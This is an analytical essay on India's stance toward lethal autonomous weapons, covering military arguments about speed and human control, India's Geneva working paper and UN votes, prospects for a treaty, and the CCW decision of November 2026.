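Some Indian officers think this whole approach suits a slower kind of war. In *The Future of Warfare*, Shivane (2026) describes battlefields crowded with algorithms that react faster than a commander. Lieutenant General Raj Shukla, a retired army commander, went further in a speech that Saxena (2026) reported. He said that AI and military autonomy had arrived "not in the loop, not on the loop, but out of the loop", and that he wanted 2027 to be the year they entered the Indian military "at machine speed". Shukla did not explicitly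 call for an end to human approval, but speed is an obvious argument for ending it. If the enemy's weapons fire without approval, a country that requires approval will fire second and lose the exchange, along with the soldiers it wanted to keep in charge.

Shukla's own figures don't fit this argument well. He says that drones near the front in Ukraine spot moving infantry within three minutes and that the infantry are destroyed within seven, which is plenty of time for a person to look at a picture. An attacker sending a drone on a flight of two and a half hours has even less excuse for not having a person look.

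Shukla makes a better point about numbers when he credits AI with making 15,000 targets possible, compared with at most 2,000 to 3,000 in earlier wars. If an officer spent five minutes on each, 15,000 targets would take 1,250 hours. Fifty officers could do that in about three working days, so careful approval depends on staffing as much as speed. Shukla doesn't say how long the 15,000 targets took, and approving them would require many more officers if they all had to be hit in one night.

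The argument from speed is right for defence against incoming missiles. A missile that appears 25 km away and travels at one kilometre per second leaves 25 seconds to respond, and others may arrive with it. In a column on the Takshashila Institution's commentary page, Nitin Pai notes that Israel and its allies intercepted nearly all of the 320 drones and missiles Iran launched in one attack. Nobody could have considered those one at a time. The draft mentions surface-to-air missiles as an older form of autonomy but makes no clear exception for them. It needs one, limited to defences that fire at incoming weapons in a defined area and that a person can switch off.

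Manvendra Singh, a politician from India's ruling party who edits a defence magazine, rejects the argument altogether. In ThePrint's *AI integration for military is risky business*, he points out that commanders already compress information from many sources into a decision within seconds, and maintains that they are right far more often than wrong. He concludes that trained soldiers must keep a "monopoly over combat". He gives no evidence for the error rate, and his claim that the human mind is far more capable here than AI could ever be is unlikely to prove true. His stronger argument is that authority over human life must not pass to a machine, which could be right even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do.

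Opinion inside the army also varies. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Puneet Ahuja, who heads strategic planning at Army Headquarters, said that AI would fundamentally change how soldiers fight but would not replace them, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam. In *AI in Modern Warfare*, Joshi (2026) wants India to adopt military AI selectively while keeping humans "ultimately in command". That phrase could mean anything from approving each strike to signing one order at the start of a war.

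Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, takes the problem of speed seriously but thinks it is further off. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that war might eventually move faster than people can handle, but that this "might take several decades". AI has advanced quickly enough that it may happen sooner.

If he is right about the direction, the danger is greatest when both sides automate. Bhatt and Bharadwaj, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), warn that losing human control could bring rapid escalation and "flash wars". For example, one side's drone could misidentify a patrol and fire, the other side's system could return fire, and both governments could learn of the fighting only after several rounds. India has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, and being fastest would be little use to it in a fight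 that started by mistake. Scharre thinks a ban is unlikely but considers "circuit breakers" vital, according to the interviewer Rodriguez. In a stock market, a circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too fast. A military version would have to halt weapons on both sides of a border, so India could not set one up alone.

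## India's official position and the prospects for a treaty

India's government accepts that autonomous weapons need some rules, but it wants narrow ones, written by states in Geneva, where it can block a text it dislikes. It sets out its position most fully in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper it submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts on 16 May 2025.

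India holds that technology is "value-neutral", so rules should cover how armed forces use a weapon and what effects it has, not its software and components. It also argues that more precise targeting could spare civilians, and it opposes any restriction on access to technology for peaceful purposes. This opposition probably stems partly from India's own experience, since other countries limited nuclear and dual-use exports to it for decades after its 1974 nuclear test.

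### What India would prohibit

India describes autonomy as a continuum, which is true but awkward, because a rule needs a cut-off. India sets its own cut-off high. A weapon is fully autonomous only if people are out of the loop throughout the identification, selection and engagement of a target. India would also leave several kinds of weapon outside the rules altogether:

- weapons already in use with a person in or on the loop
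- uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that are not lethal
- weapons not designed for use against humans

The last exclusion is partly sensible. India reasons that the ethical problem lies in handing life-and-death decisions to machines, and a gun that shoots down incoming missiles makes no such decision. The exclusion would supply the exception for missile defence that the Takshashila draft lacks. But it might also exempt the loitering drone over the road, because it is designed to destroy tanks, even though their crews would die. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The words "in practice" would make that exemption much harder to claim.

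The exclusion of uncrewed vehicles is harder to interpret. If it covers armed drones, little is left to regulate. India may mean only that lacking a crew does not by itself make a vehicle an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't explain the exclusion.

Among the remaining weapons, India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous ones "which cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). This is close to circular, because any use of such weapons is already illegal. The ban would apply only to use, so a state could still develop and stockpile them. India wants each state to implement any other regulations according to its own policies. The safeguards India lists, which include testing, automatic deactivation and training for commanders, are voluntary.

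### Control before launch, responsibility after it

India explained what it means by human control in its statement to the group on 2 September 2025. The chair had proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India objected that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019 and on "control" in 2023, but never on the two together. It was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase, but argued that it does not require continuous human involvement while the weapon operates. In India's view, decisions made earlier, during design, programming and mission planning, should be enough.

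For the army's planned 1,000 km drone, this could mean that human control ends at take-off. Engineers would have written the recognition software, an officer would choose the area and type of target, and nobody would need to look at the truck two and a half hours later. The Takshashila draft would require an operator to confirm the target and be able to stop the strike.

The working paper also places "ultimate responsibility" on the human operator or user in every case. This usefully rules out blaming the machine, but it fits badly with the position that decisions by designers and planners can count as human control, because the operator may then answer for a choice that other people made years earlier. "User" might be broad enough to include the commander, which would help. India also asks the group not to prejudge the law on state responsibility, whereas Madhavan makes the state ultimately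 responsible.

India's other statements on military AI do not make clear how much human control it wants. In February 2026 the army spoke of institutionalised human control, which could mean an officer's approval of each strike or just procedures fixed in advance. India is developing a domestic framework for trustworthy military AI. Its submission to the UN Secretary-General, *AI in the military domain and its implications*, lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human control is not among them, although elsewhere in the submission India calls human judgement and oversight essential.

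India also refused to endorse the non-binding declaration on military AI from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, which 35 of 85 states signed. India's caution therefore extends beyond treaties.

### Why India prefers Geneva

India considers a binding treaty premature mainly because states don't agree on what they would be regulating. In its working paper, India calls a common definition essential and points out that the group has no shared understanding of autonomy. This describes the talks fairly, but any member can keep India's condition from being met, because the definition itself needs consensus.

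India supports the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) on the grounds that it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns. India is a party to the convention and all five of its protocols. The consensus rule must also appeal to India, though India does not give it as a reason.

The same preference probably explains most of India's votes at the UN General Assembly. These are the results in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does:

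| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* explains. In 2024 the Assembly went further and ordered talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In its November 2024 explanation, India said it abstained because the Geneva group was already dealing with the full range of concerns. It probably voted no in 2023 for a similar reason.

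The 2025 resolution instead called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). India voted for it and, in its November 2025 explanation of vote, thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. The shift across India's three votes seems to owe at least as much to changes in the resolution as to changes in India's position.

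India supported the resolution but abstained on two operative paragraphs and on a preamble paragraph about human rights law, according to the UN's record of the vote. It explained only the last abstention, saying that human rights law is outside the committee's subject. In a separate explanation on military AI, it added that it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts the supporters of the 2026 resolution, but India's vote that year is not established.

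### Treaty, principles or existing law

Most states want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Newsweek that only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Fewer have committed to a particular text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the Geneva group's draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the number had passed 70 by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW. That is a narrow majority of the convention's 128 parties, but under its consensus rule a majority can't launch negotiations.

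The best argument for a treaty is about predictability. Türk wants to ban systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the attack is proportionate, so existing law already implies some limit. But each government now decides for itself where that limit lies, usually in secret and after it has paid for the weapon. A treaty would set the limit beforehand and apply it to every state that joins. The UN and the Red Cross also make a moral argument, warning in August 2026 that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

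Another option is a set of non-binding principles, which might suit the United States. When the November 2026 conference opened, Edwards reported that the United States was likely to oppose treaty negotiations there. A good argument for this approach is that software changes every few months and treaties take years to amend, so guidelines could keep up better. They might also attract the states that build the weapons, which would do more for civilians than a strict treaty among states that don't. The second point looks weaker after A Coruña, where most of the states did not sign even a non-binding text.

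Others, especially Russia, argue that existing law is enough. The law of war forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks by any means, so it is already illegal to use a drone that can't tell a tank from a bus on a road full of buses. A special treaty might even be taken to allow whatever it doesn't mention. This argument relies heavily on states checking their own weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to review the legality of every new weapon, but neither India nor the United States has joined that protocol. Existing law also does little about cases where a drone hits a bus and no person intended or foresaw it.

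India's position overlaps with all of these. It relies on existing law for most purposes and favours voluntary safeguards, but also supports a limited prohibition. According to the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily, the Geneva-based funder Lex International named India as an opponent in September 2026, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. That is roughly right about a binding treaty now, but India voted for the 2025 resolution, which the other three voted against.

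### Landmines and verification

Campaigners can respond to the great powers' reluctance by pursuing a treaty without them. In 1997, after the CCW had produced only modest limits on landmines, a group of states agreed a complete ban outside it, which the United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

India's conduct on landmines suggests that a treaty made outside the CCW can influence states that don't join it. In its November 2025 explanations, India supported the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, noted its moratorium on exporting them and said that it regularly attends the mine ban treaty's meetings as an observer. But it keeps the mines because it thinks states with long borders have a legitimate need for them. India has also stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, and it credits this change to the CCW's own landmine protocol, which it did join. If states made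 a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, India would probably stay outside it and send observers, and might adopt a few of the rules.

The precedent is now somewhat weaker. Reuters reported in March 2026 that European countries had been leaving the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. When the First Committee backed that treaty in November 2025 by 154 votes to 1, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained along with India. The five European countries had given up mines when they felt safe, but wanted them back once they felt threatened. Autonomous weapons are more useful than mines, so countries would be more tempted to leave a treaty banning them.

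Sceptics also object that nobody could verify compliance, because an army could install one version of a drone's software for inspections and another for combat. This matters a lot to India, which has two hostile neighbours. If India complied and China cheated, Indian soldiers would be at greater risk. Yet India's working paper does not mention verification and proposes only voluntary exchanges of best practices and risk assessments.

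The objection is strong against a treaty that depends on inspecting code, but weaker against limits that outsiders can partly observe, such as how long a weapon loiters or whether it attacks people. States have also made rules they could not verify, including the ban on biological weapons and most of the law of war. Such rules still affect what ministries buy, what lawyers approve and what officers are taught. They restrain governments that mostly intend to obey, but give little protection against one that doesn't.

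### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Geneva group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a UN preparatory committee (2026) that the group had finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus. The mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Some campaigners complained that states had diluted both the definition of an autonomous weapon and the measures to protect civilians. The CCW's review conference, from 16 November, was then to decide what to do with the text.

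Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had signalled this at the group's last session, where its delegate accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental groups did not "politicise" the work or accuse member states of anything, according to the UN's transcript (2026).

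Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). On 21 November the delegates instead decided to start developing rules, gave experts two years to draw up a text, and left open whether it would be legally binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that a majority favoured a binding agreement but that states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

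The experts now have to write rules instead of listing elements, and they have a deadline, so "dead end" is too harsh. But they have made little progress since 2023 on whether the result will bind anyone, which is the question that divides states most.

The conference worked by consensus, so India must at least have let the decision pass. It is not clear whether India pushed for the open wording or merely accepted it. The outcome suits India well because the work stays in the CCW, where India keeps its veto, and India is not committed to a treaty.

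A strong binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely, because either the United States or Russia could block it alone. A non-binding text is more plausible, as is a protocol that bans little beyond what is already illegal. India's working paper would be a convenient model for such a protocol. If the result disappoints the majority, some states may seek a separate treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines. In den Bosch warned in March that a failure to agree could lead to this, and the November decision probably postpones that choice until 2028.

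### Menon and his government compared

Menon and the government can be compared directly on only a few points:

| Question | Menon | India's government |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | India should declare that AI will never launch on its own | Humans will take decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| AI elsewhere in the nuclear forces | Wants it, especially to protect command and control | Says it could improve these systems |
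| Drones and swarms | Wants India to build more of them | The army is seeking long-range drones with AI targeting |
| Human approval of each conventional strike | Silent | Earlier decisions can be enough |
| Who answers for a wrongful strike | Silent | The operator or user |
| Ban on conventional autonomous weapons | Silent | Only on using those that cannot comply with the law |
| Binding treaty, and where to negotiate it | Silent | Premature; keep the talks in the CCW |

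Menon and the Indian government mostly agree on the questions both have addressed. They want the technology, and they want people to make the nuclear decision. Menon's silence on other questions doesn't show that he supports the government's position. His career as a former Military Adviser is not a reliable guide to whether he shares its dislike of treaties, because officers with similar careers can hold quite particular views, as another retired general, Shivane, has shown. Menon's nuclear proposal also doesn't imply that he wants a person to approve every drone strike. A mistaken nuclear launch is so much worse than a mistaken drone strike that he could consistently demand a human decision only for the nuclear launch.

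India's promise that humans will decide on nuclear use could still allow an automatic retaliation system that a leader had switched on, which Menon's wording would rule out. This difference matters more because of India's argument in Geneva, made about conventional weapons, that earlier decisions can count as human control. India has not applied that argument to nuclear weapons, but it would make such a system easier to defend.
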